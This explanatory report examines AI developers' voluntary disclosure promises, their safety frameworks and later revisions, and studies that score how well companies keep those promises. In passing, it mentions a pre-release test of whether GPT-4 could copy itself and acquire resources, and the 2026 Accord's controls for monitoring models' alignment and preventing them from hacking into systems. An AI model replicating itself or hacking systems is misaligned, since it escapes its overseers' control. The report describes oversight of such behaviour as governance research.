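# Do AI developers disclose what they promise, and how can outsiders judge whether to trust them?

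## What have AI developers promised to disclose?

The companies that build the most capable AI models also run most of the tests of how dangerous those models might be, so governments, customers and the public learn about the risks largely from them. *US AI accord*, in Business Standard, describes the worry that this makes the developer both the creator and the main assessor of its own technology. Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others have made disclosure promises, meaning public statements that they will publish certain kinds of information or give it to a named party. Almost all of these promises are voluntary. The companies made some to the White House and some to the British and South Korean governments, and wrote others alone as company policy.

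### Tests, reports and policies

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Testers might give a model a program with a known security hole and count how often it finds and exploits it. Red-teaming is a type of evaluation in which testers pose as malicious users and try to get harmful help from the model.

A system card, also called a model card or safety report by some developers, is the report a developer publishes on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI said in a statement for the February 2025 Paris AI summit that it publishes system cards for the new frontier systems it deploys. Frontier systems are those at or near the limit of current capability. An early example is the GPT-4 card from March 2023. In it, OpenAI reported that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, had tested early versions of the model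 for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources, and had found them ineffective at doing so.

The Alignment Research Center was acting as an outside evaluator, an organisation other than the developer that tests the developer's models or examines its safety practices. Some outside evaluators belong to governments, such as the AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute.

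A system card covers one model or system, while a safety framework is the developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The first version of OpenAI's framework, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023 (OpenAI, 2025). It rated each category of risk from low to critical, and OpenAI promised to release a model only if it rated medium or lower after OpenAI added safeguards. A high rating was therefore a threshold, meaning a level of capability or risk at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt.

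### Promising to test and promising to publish

A developer might promise to test whether each new model can help people make biological weapons, and to publish the results. It could keep only one part of that promise, either by testing thoroughly and publishing nothing or by publishing a polished report on a rushed test.

Anyone can check online whether the report exists and when it appeared. It is much harder to establish whether the tests took place as described, because the report is the developer's own account. Readers need something to check it against, such as raw results or confirmation from an outside evaluator. A missing report shows that the developer did not publish one, but the developer may still have run the tests.

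In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept their 2023 promises. On average, they found enough to satisfy 53% of the items on their scoring sheet. They stress that the companies had promised publication in only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. A company could have kept its promise to protect its models from theft without publishing any evidence of it. A zero on the scoring sheet means that the researchers did not find sufficient documentation from the company.

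### Who receives the information

Developers tend to give the public the least detailed information, because rivals and would-be attackers can read it too. They can show governments more in confidence, but outsiders may then be unable to tell whether they kept their promises. At the UK's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the AI Safety Institute that access.

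The United States made a similar arrangement in June 2026, when President Trump signed an order for the government to examine frontier models before their public release. Fortune (2026) described it as a voluntary collaboration with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An earlier draft proposed a 90-day review window, which the signed order cut to 30 days, according to *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (PPC Land, 2026). In August, officials met the leading developers at the White House to clear up confusion about how the government would regulate such models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government was not publishing the rules. This leaves outsiders worse off than the Bletchley promise did, because they cannot compare a company's conduct with rules they cannot read.

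The remaining audience is evaluators under contract, who may see a model before release or internal documents that readers of a system card will not see. What they can tell the public depends on the contract. A developer that may approve, change or block what they publish has editorial control. Some developers have gone further and pledged to host embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company.

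### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of the White House fact sheet under the title *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

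Most of the eight commitments are promises to act. In the text, which OpenAI reproduced in *Moving AI governance forward*, the companies promise to red-team their models, secure unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward outsiders who find flaws, develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images, and support research on social risks and on problems such as climate change and cancer. They also promise to "work toward" sharing information on risks with other companies and governments, which has more to do with a forum for sharing than with any particular document.

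In the commitment on public reporting, the companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". A report should include the safety evaluations conducted, the limitations that affect how people should use the model, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. It should include results on dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Under the red-teaming commitment, companies will also describe their red-teaming and safety procedures in these reports.

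The wording of that sentence narrows the duty. It excludes models that a company uses internally and never releases, as well as releases that are not "significant", a word the text does not define. It also sets no deadline, so a developer that publishes its report two months after releasing the model can argue that it has kept its word.

The phrase "within scope" narrows the duty further. In the July version, commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. It is unclear whether "current" refers to July 2023 or to the day of release. If it refers to July 2023, nearly every leading model since then is in scope, but if it refers to the day of release, a developer whose new model is just behind the best one on the market owes no report on it, however capable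 the model is.

Wang and colleagues note that for the September round, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced one. This covers developers who trail the field, but it still leaves out a smaller, cheaper model that is less powerful than the company's flagship, even if far more people use it.

The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force, but they did not specify whose regulations. The European Union and California have since passed laws that require some of the same disclosures, so companies and critics could disagree about whether part of the promise has lapsed. The executive order that built on the commitments is no longer in force after the change of government in Washington, but Wang and colleagues found that nobody had undone the commitments themselves.

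PBS reported at the time, in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Two years later, Wang and colleagues called it a key design flaw that the commitments included no mechanism for monitoring implementation or reporting on it publicly.

### Company frameworks and the Seoul commitments of 2024

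Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own that December. Neither company had an obligation to any government to publish one at the time. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen organisations, including these two, promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework.

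AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 signatories. Nine had already signed the White House commitments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and Inflection AI. The other seven were Mistral AI in France, Zhipu.ai in China, Samsung Electronics and Naver in South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI in the United States. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

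The promise is to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. It has a document and a date, which the White House text never combined. The commitments also spell out much of the approach that the framework should demonstrate:

- the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, with an explanation of how the organisation chose them and specific examples
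- how the organisation will keep risks below those thresholds
- what it will do if a model reaches one, up to a commitment "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all"

The duties that apply after publication are vaguer. Signatories will give "public transparency on the implementation" of these commitments, with exceptions, and will explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks. They may change their approach, but must then publish updates with their reasons. A closing note reads: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The signatories did not specify who should be able to make this assessment, and if only the developer can, the note adds little for outsiders.

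The sixteen companies also affirmed a list of current best practices, including public reporting of capabilities and limitations, that copies the headings of the eight White House commitments almost word for word. Companies such as Samsung and Naver therefore accepted the heading on public reporting without the paragraph on what a report should contain. The Seoul definition of "frontier" is slightly wider than the White House definition of July 2023 because it includes models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones.

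Here too, no one was responsible for enforcement. Computer Weekly asked the British science ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, and the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". When the deadline came, the organisers of the Paris summit left out of the programme any follow-up on the published frameworks, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from RUSI, a London defence and security think tank.

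At least one developer, OpenAI, treated the Seoul commitments as a continuing duty. In its Paris statement, it tied a planned revision of its Preparedness Framework to the Seoul requirement that companies keep reviewing their internal accountability. But each company decides what to promise in its own framework. It picks the thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed one, and writes the system card that reports the judgement.

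### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The executives were Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed commitments in both 2023 and 2024, attended but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

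*Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, in The Tribune, describes four layers of controls and audits that each company agreed to. The company will run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment, and that ensure the models do not hack into systems. An internal team and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" will each check that the controls work. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all three layers and ensure that the company fixes any problems they find.

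None of the Accord's four layers requires publication, and the auditor's report goes to the board committee. The companies had promised public reports in 2023 without naming an auditor, but their 2026 promise of an auditor doesn't include public reports. The signatories say the layers will give confidence to each company, its customers and the public, and Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step" in a post that The Western Journal reprinted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The Accord may well improve what the companies do, but people outside them cannot read the audit, so the public's confidence in it has to rest on the standing of the auditor, whom the company chooses. Business Standard points out that the Accord establishes no common auditor and no single testing method.

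Trump called the Accord "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reported that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, described it as voluntary.

The signatories agreed to dates later, at a meeting with officials on 3 December 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of the result. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to announce by the same day a process for putting the internal controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. Of these items, outsiders can expect to read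 only the announcement of the process.

| Promise | Who signed | What they must publish | By when | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies: 7 in July 2023, 8 in September 2023, Apple in July 2024 | A report on each significant new public release within scope | No date | The text names nobody |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 organisations at first, more by February 2025 | A safety framework, public information on its implementation, and reasons for any change of approach | Framework by the Paris summit of February 2025; no date for the rest | The text names nobody |
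| Companies' own frameworks, from 2023 | Each company alone | Whatever the company writes into its framework | The company decides | The company itself, unless a statute applies |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Nothing under the four layers; an announcement of a process for internal controls, agreed in December 2026 | 31 December 2026 for the announcement | No regulator; each company's board committee reviews compliance |

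### Accepted reasons for withholding information

Developers' promises to publish allow them to withhold some information, and there are legitimate reasons to do so. The clearest is that some details are hazardous. If a system card printed the questions on which a model gave real help with a pathogen, along with the answers, readers could use it as a set of instructions.

Wang and colleagues accept that a developer may withhold details of how it guards its model weights and watches for disloyal staff, because a full description would help a thief. The White House commitments ask companies to be open about safety and also to protect unreleased weights as core intellectual property, two aims that can conflict.

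Trade secrets include training methods and data, which a rival could copy. Privacy is a concern when the evidence consists of real people's conversations with a model, as it may in a report on misuse. A company may also stay quiet for legal reasons, because a plaintiff could use a published admission in court or a confidentiality agreement could forbid publication. Wang and colleagues add that a company sometimes lacks sole authority to release information it has shared with a government or another company.

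These reasons for withholding information are loosely worded, so it is unclear how much they cover. Under the White House text, the developer decides what is "responsible" to disclose. Under the Seoul text, a company can withhold whatever might "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. If the proportionality test applies to both risk and commercial information, a slight increase in risk doesn't justify withholding information that would greatly benefit the public. But the test could also be read as applying only to commercial information, in which case any increase in risk is enough.

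The Seoul signatories agreed that more detailed information they cannot make public should still go to "trusted actors", including their home governments. A good reason to withhold information from the public therefore does not automatically justify withholding it from everyone.

Most of these reasons also apply only to particular details of a report. A developer can withhold its test questions about pathogens and still publish who ran the test, when, on which version of the model, and whether the result crossed a threshold. Wang and colleagues think that companies can probably release some additional information without harming their finances, reputation or security. The usual way to withhold only the sensitive details is redaction, the removal of specific information from a report before publication. If the developer marks the redaction and gives the reason, readers at least know that something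 is missing and can consider whether the reason fits.

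## How firm are the promises, and what happens when one is rewritten?

A developer can improve its record of keeping promises by promising less. Suppose two companies each release ten models in a year. The first promised a safety report for every release and publishes nine. The second promised reports only for "major" releases, decides that three of its models were major, and publishes reports for those three. The second company has a perfect record and the first has broken its promise, even though the first published three times as many reports. A tally of kept and broken promises is hard to interpret without knowing how much each promise required.

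### What would show that a promise is broken

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third version of the company's safety framework, contains the sentence "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." If more than six months pass without a new report, Anthropic has broken the promise, and anyone can confirm that by checking the dates on its website.

Few promises are so easy to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the wording of twelve companies' frameworks. OpenAI, for example, commits to releasing its test results "for major deployments". To show that OpenAI had broken this promise, a critic would need to find a release without published results and show that it was major, perhaps by citing an announcement in which OpenAI called it that. OpenAI could reply that it had only updated an existing model.

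Microsoft promises to share its evaluations and each model's risk classification publicly, "with care taken to minimize information hazards". Publishing nothing about a model the framework covers would break this promise, but leaving out one result probably would not, because Microsoft can treat that result as a hazard.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, says only that it aims to share information, and only with government authorities, if a model reaches one of its thresholds and poses a "material risk to overall public safety". To show that the company had broken this promise, an outsider would have to know that the model had reached the threshold, that the company considered the risk material, and that it made no attempt to tell a government. The company holds the evidence on all three. Even proof that no government received the information would not show a breach, because the company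 may have tried to share it and failed.

The weakest wording is "may". In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some situations, but in the August version it wrote that it "may notify" them. xAI cannot break the August wording, because it also allows xAI not to notify them.

There is a case for loose wording. Stelling and colleagues point out that a framework can also help a company learn, and that a company that commits to its methods too early may run the wrong tests. But a framework written for learning gives outsiders little to hold the company to. Stelling and colleagues think current frameworks suit internal learning better than public accountability.

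### How the twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. On each criterion, a framework scored 0% if it did not mention the matter, 100% if it met the highest possible standard, or one of five values in between. The researchers gave "we may consider" a lower score than "we will". One researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored the fourth, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

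Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their safety practices, so low scores are unsurprising. But they calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best provision for each criterion from the twelve frameworks. Most companies could therefore promise much more than they do by copying provisions that other companies already have.

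The overall score barely measures disclosure, because the most relevant criterion, transparency of evaluation results, makes up only 1.25% of it. Scores on that criterion ranged from 0% to 77%. A company's promises to share results with the public, governments and other relevant parties count for 85% of the criterion's score. The other 15% depends on whether the company promises to give up editorial control over outside evaluators' reports, and all twelve companies scored zero on that part.

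Anthropic scored 90% on the first part, which gives 0.85 × 90 = 76.5, rounded to 77%. It had promised to publish summaries of its reports on each deployed model's capabilities and safeguards, to send results to its staff, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust (an oversight body outside the board), and to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than the company's standard level.

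OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 75% on the first part, which gave them 64% on the criterion as a whole. OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each category of risk it tracks, and its reasons for releasing the model. It lost marks because it did not promise to alert anyone if a model reached its highest threshold, "Critical". Microsoft earned its marks because it promised to publish information and appears to share details of its safeguards with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

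Google DeepMind scored 50% on the first part and 43% on the criterion, because it did not commit to publishing evaluation results. Magic, which makes AI for programming, and the South Korean company Naver scored 0%.

These percentages measure what companies promise, not how much they publish, which can be more or less than they promised. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite committing to share evaluation results. They also took each promise at face value, so a company could score well for a threshold it had set too high to catch anything dangerous. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall but scored only 21% on transparency of evaluation results.

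The scores are also out of date for at least one company. The study was first published in December 2025, and its 2026 revision still rates version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which version 3.0 replaced in February 2026. Anthropic lists three more versions from April and May, and the changelog in a later edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds version 3.4, dated 8 July. The researchers rescored Google DeepMind and xAI when those companies replaced their frameworks during the study. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks, so some of their scores may be out of date too.

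### Anthropic's rewritten policy

The first version of Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required a stricter level for more capable models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, under this version Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

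This pledge made the policy unusual because it committed the company to stop regardless of what its rivals did. The pledge had weakened somewhat before 2026. Stelling and colleagues found that the policy's first version mentioned planning for a pause, but version 2.2 did not. Version 2.2 also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer built equally dangerous models without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act.

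| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Anthropic will pause training of more capable models, and may withdraw a released model as a last resort | Anthropic will carry out its own listed plans, but "cannot commit" to its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally |
| Rivals' behaviour | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if rivals lack them | Anthropic aims to follow the industry-wide recommendations where it is confident that rivals are doing the same |
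| Public reports | Summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards when Anthropic deploys a model | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Outside review | About once a year, on whether Anthropic followed its main procedures | In certain circumstances, on the reasoning and decisions in a Risk Report |

The new Risk Reports are meant to do more than the old summaries. Each covers all of Anthropic's public models, and any internal model that Anthropic thinks poses significant additional risk. It must explain how the models' capabilities, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards fit together, estimate the overall risk, and give Anthropic's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify it. It should also describe any gap between Anthropic's safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. Anthropic may redact parts of the public version, but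 outside reviewers would see all or nearly all of the text and publish their assessment. Anthropic said in February that its current models did not yet require such a review, although it was running pilots.

The Roadmap sets out public goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment. Anthropic says it will grade itself on them but describes them as "not hard commitments". Missing a goal therefore doesn't break a promise, as long as Anthropic reports the miss.

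Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change, including that the thresholds proved much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not establish that the risk is high. Laboratory trials might help, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic says that it applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases, but that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking others to act.

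Another reason is that some of the later safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its highest safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. It also found that governments had moved slowly and that the political climate had turned against regulation.

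In the policy itself, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It says this could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" and says it wants to prepare for it.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, expected the change to upset people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself.

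The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, had a panel of outside experts review the developers' safety practices. The resulting Index recommends that Anthropic reverse the "walk-back" and restore the credibility of its commitments. The reviewers also complain that companies across the industry are moving the goalposts. Stelling and colleagues describe a related worry that, when safeguards depend on what rivals do, a company that lowers its own standards also lowers the baseline for the others. But they also cite the Frontier Model Forum's point that fixed standards could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

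The complaint about credibility holds even if Anthropic is right that pausing alone would do more harm than good. A pledge to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company that made it, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had to pause. Karnofsky's reply is partly persuasive, because someone who had read version 2.2 closely would not have counted on a pause in the middle of a race. But they could reasonably have counted on one if no rival had triggered the exit, and version 3.0 removed that assurance.

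The old pledge was also harder to check than its firm wording suggested. It depended on whether Anthropic's models had crossed certain thresholds, which Anthropic itself often could not say, so an outsider would have struggled to show a breach. The promise of regular Risk Reports is much easier to check. In effect, Anthropic has replaced a promise to act with a promise to publish, and it could keep the new promise by reporting that a safeguard is missing without adding it.

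### Did four companies weaken their pledges to pause?

The Institute's reviewers concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported the finding but cautioned that the Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. This could well affect the grades they gave, but it matters less for a claim about what companies wrote, which anyone can check against the documents.

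The comparison above confirms the finding for Anthropic, but only partly for Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify a release by arguing that its model adds little to the risk that rivals' models already pose. Version 2.0 had no such provision. The change weakens the conditions for release rather than a pledge to pause. The company scored only 10% for its commitment to halt work when safeguards fall short, so version 3.0 had little of a pause pledge to begin with.

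The version of OpenAI's framework that Stelling and colleagues scored still contained a pledge to "halt further development" at the Critical threshold. It also allowed OpenAI to consider rivals' practices when judging whether its own safeguards were adequate. Stelling and colleagues did not compare this version with what OpenAI promised in 2023, so their scores don't show whether it is weaker.

The finding is hardest to confirm for Meta. Stelling and colleagues praised it as the only company with both a clear commitment to stop development until safeguards were sufficient and a clear process for deciding when to stop. The commitment applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta could continue if a rival's model already made the same catastrophe possible. Stelling and colleagues record no earlier, firmer version, so the finding probably rests on a later revision. The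 Institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, so it could have included one.

Still, the companies have been moving towards pledges that depend on what other companies do. The Institute reports that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Their proposals would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries stopped at once, on identical and verifiable terms. The companies have not defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide. Until the conditions for stopping are met, which may never happen, a company can continue development without breaking its pledge.

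### How to judge a company after it changes its promise

A fair record should not count every revision as a broken promise, because that would punish companies for updating their frameworks as they learn and encourage them to promise nothing specific. It should also compare a company's conduct with the text in force at the time. Otherwise, a company could erase a breach by rewriting the rule afterwards.

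Outsiders should judge each action by the version of the promise in force that day, and keep a separate log of revisions. For each revision, the log should give the date, the change in wording, how much public notice the company gave, and its stated reason. Notice and reasons need separate entries because a company may explain a change at length on the day it takes effect, or announce it months ahead without explaining it.

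Grok 4 is a useful test of the rule. xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds in February 2025, released the model in July, and left the thresholds out of its final framework in August. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations exceeded the draft's thresholds. The August text doesn't affect whether xAI kept its word in July. The log should also record that the February text was a draft, since xAI could argue that it was not yet binding.

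Timing matters when a revision comes just before a release. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before the company released Claude Opus 4, which required the ASL-3 safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that the revision weakened the ASL-3 standard for protecting models against disloyal or compromised insiders, and that Anthropic gave no justification. Under the rule, an outsider tests Anthropic's security for Opus 4 against the weaker standard. Anthropic might meet it, but readers could see in the log that the company had changed the standard about a week before the release.

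In the entry for version 3.0, Anthropic would do better on explaining its changes than on giving notice of them. It explained the change at length, and Stelling and colleagues cite it as an example of how openly a company can revise its framework. But the announcement is dated 24 February 2026, the same day the policy took effect. In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to update the public text before any changes took effect, but it set no minimum period, so even a few hours' notice would have been enough. Anthropic's list of versions includes a marked-up comparison with the previous text for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, which had the largest changes.

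Google DeepMind's revision also made parts of its framework less specific. Version 2.0 named the internal councils involved in decisions, while version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function". One threshold for AI that speeds up AI research was defined in version 2.0 as a substantial acceleration, such as a doubling, over the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 refers instead to "historical rates". But version 3.0 is also the only one of the twelve frameworks to include all four risk areas that the researchers looked for.

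Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes that weakened Google DeepMind's and xAI's frameworks. Google and xAI had promised at the Seoul summit to publish their reasons for such changes. They were free to rewrite their frameworks, but if they did not explain the changes, they broke that promise.

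## What do systematic comparisons of promises and disclosures find?

Comparing sixteen companies on eight promises takes a more formal method than checking one promise against one company's documents, because two careful readers can disagree about whether a vague paragraph in a model card keeps a vaguely worded promise. Researchers have borrowed their method from older indexes of corporate behaviour, such as the one by Ranking Digital Rights, a group that has scored telecoms and technology companies on users' rights since 2015.

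Wang and colleagues applied the method to the White House commitments of 2023, which were promises companies had made. The Foundation Model Transparency Index and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index instead use their own lists of what a developer ought to disclose or do, so a company can do badly on either index without having broken a promise.

### From promise to score

The researchers first split each promise into indicators, which are items on a scoring sheet, each with a stated rule for what published information satisfies it. Wang and colleagues took 30 excerpts from the eight White House commitments, two to seven from each. For each excerpt, they asked whether each of 16 companies' documents showed that the company had done what the words describe. This required 480 yes-or-no answers.

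Wang and colleagues accepted as evidence only what a company had itself published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They thought this was fairer because each company controls its own score. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship model on that date.

They searched press releases, technical reports, model cards and company policies by hand. Then they used a script to send a standard question about each company and indicator to Perplexity, an AI search service, and they read the pages it linked to.

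Two of the researchers scored every answer separately, each noting a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so the scores involve a fair amount of judgement. Wang and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments. The whole team discussed the other 117 until they agreed on a score for each.

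Some researchers then show companies their draft scores and invite corrections. Wang and colleagues describe no such stage, and it can make a large difference. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, sent drafts to 13 developers, who corrected or added to their entries on 18.9 of the 100 indicators on average. Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. (Alexander Wan is the first author of the index, and Jennifer Wang of the White House study.)

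Last, the researchers calculate each company's transparency score, which is the share of indicators that its public information satisfies. The score measures disclosure, not safety. Wang and colleagues gave every indicator equal weight, so public reporting, with seven indicators, counts for much more than the promise to reward outsiders who find flaws, with two. If each commitment had equal weight, the average company would score 49% instead of 53%.

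### One indicator, two companies

Companies agreed under the public reporting commitment to publish the results of the attacks they ran on a model to judge whether it was fit for release. Wang and colleagues treated this as one indicator.

Amazon wrote in its technical report on Nova, its flagship at the end of 2024, that testers inside and outside the company had red-teamed the models by hand and automatically. It did not give the results, so it scored 0. Anthropic scored 1 for an addendum to its Claude 3.5 model card, which included results from red-teaming with images as well as text.

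Anthropic satisfied all seven indicators on public reporting, and Amazon satisfied six (86%). Across all 30 indicators, Amazon satisfied 20 (67%), and one more would have raised its score to 70%.

Amazon still got the point for internal red-teaming because it had described doing it. The rule for Anthropic's point requires publishing only some results, so readers can't tell from the score how many Anthropic left out.

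### What companies published about the White House commitments

The 16 companies satisfied about half of the indicators on average (52% according to Wang and colleagues' published abstract, 53% according to the paper itself). OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The top six companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. The scoring slightly favours members because two indicators concern sharing information with other companies, and the researchers largely awarded those points for belonging to the Forum. But two points out of 30 are worth only about 7 percentage points, so most of the 33-point gap must have other causes.

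The commitment to protect unreleased model weights had the lowest average score, which is 17% in the abstract but 23% in the tables. The difference comes from Palantir's score. The text includes Palantir among the eleven companies that scored zero, while the tables give it 100%. The average is low either way, but Palantir's score needs correcting in one or the other.

The commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies that make no such models received the points automatically. Anthropic got four points this way. Without those indicators, it would have satisfied 20 of 26, or 77%. The average was still high, at 84%, among the eight companies that do make audio or visual models.

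Companies averaged 64% on public reporting, the most relevant commitment here. All 16 had described what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had published safety evaluations. Five companies had published results of adversarial testing, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had published both. OpenAI satisfied five of the seven indicators, because the researchers did not find an adequate account of its flagship model's limitations or appropriate uses.

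The companies had promised to publish, so these zeros come close to showing broken promises. But they don't prove a breach in any one case, because the commitment covered only significant releases within scope, and a company's flagship may not have qualified.

Some companies had published their own accounts of how they kept the commitments, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with parts of them. Meta counted its public model documents as sharing information with companies and governments, but the researchers gave points only for sharing information that was not already public. The researchers' reading is more natural because the commitments deal with public reports separately, but the text does not rule out Meta's. Salesforce pointed to its program for rewarding outsiders who find security flaws, but had not stated that the program covered its AI systems.

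### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that companies build products on. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton, MIT and other universities have scored the developers of these models in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release; and 36 concern how people use it and how the developer monitors that use.

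Many of these indicators go well beyond what companies promised to disclose. They include how much clean water a developer used to build its model and how much the model cost. A low score shows that a company discloses little, whether or not it agreed to disclose more.

Two members of the team scored each company on each indicator, and they agreed on 89.4% of the scores. Agreement was well below that in the White House study, at 75.6%, probably because the index team writes its own indicators and can make them precise. The two studies are not independent, because Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both, and Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the first edition of the index.

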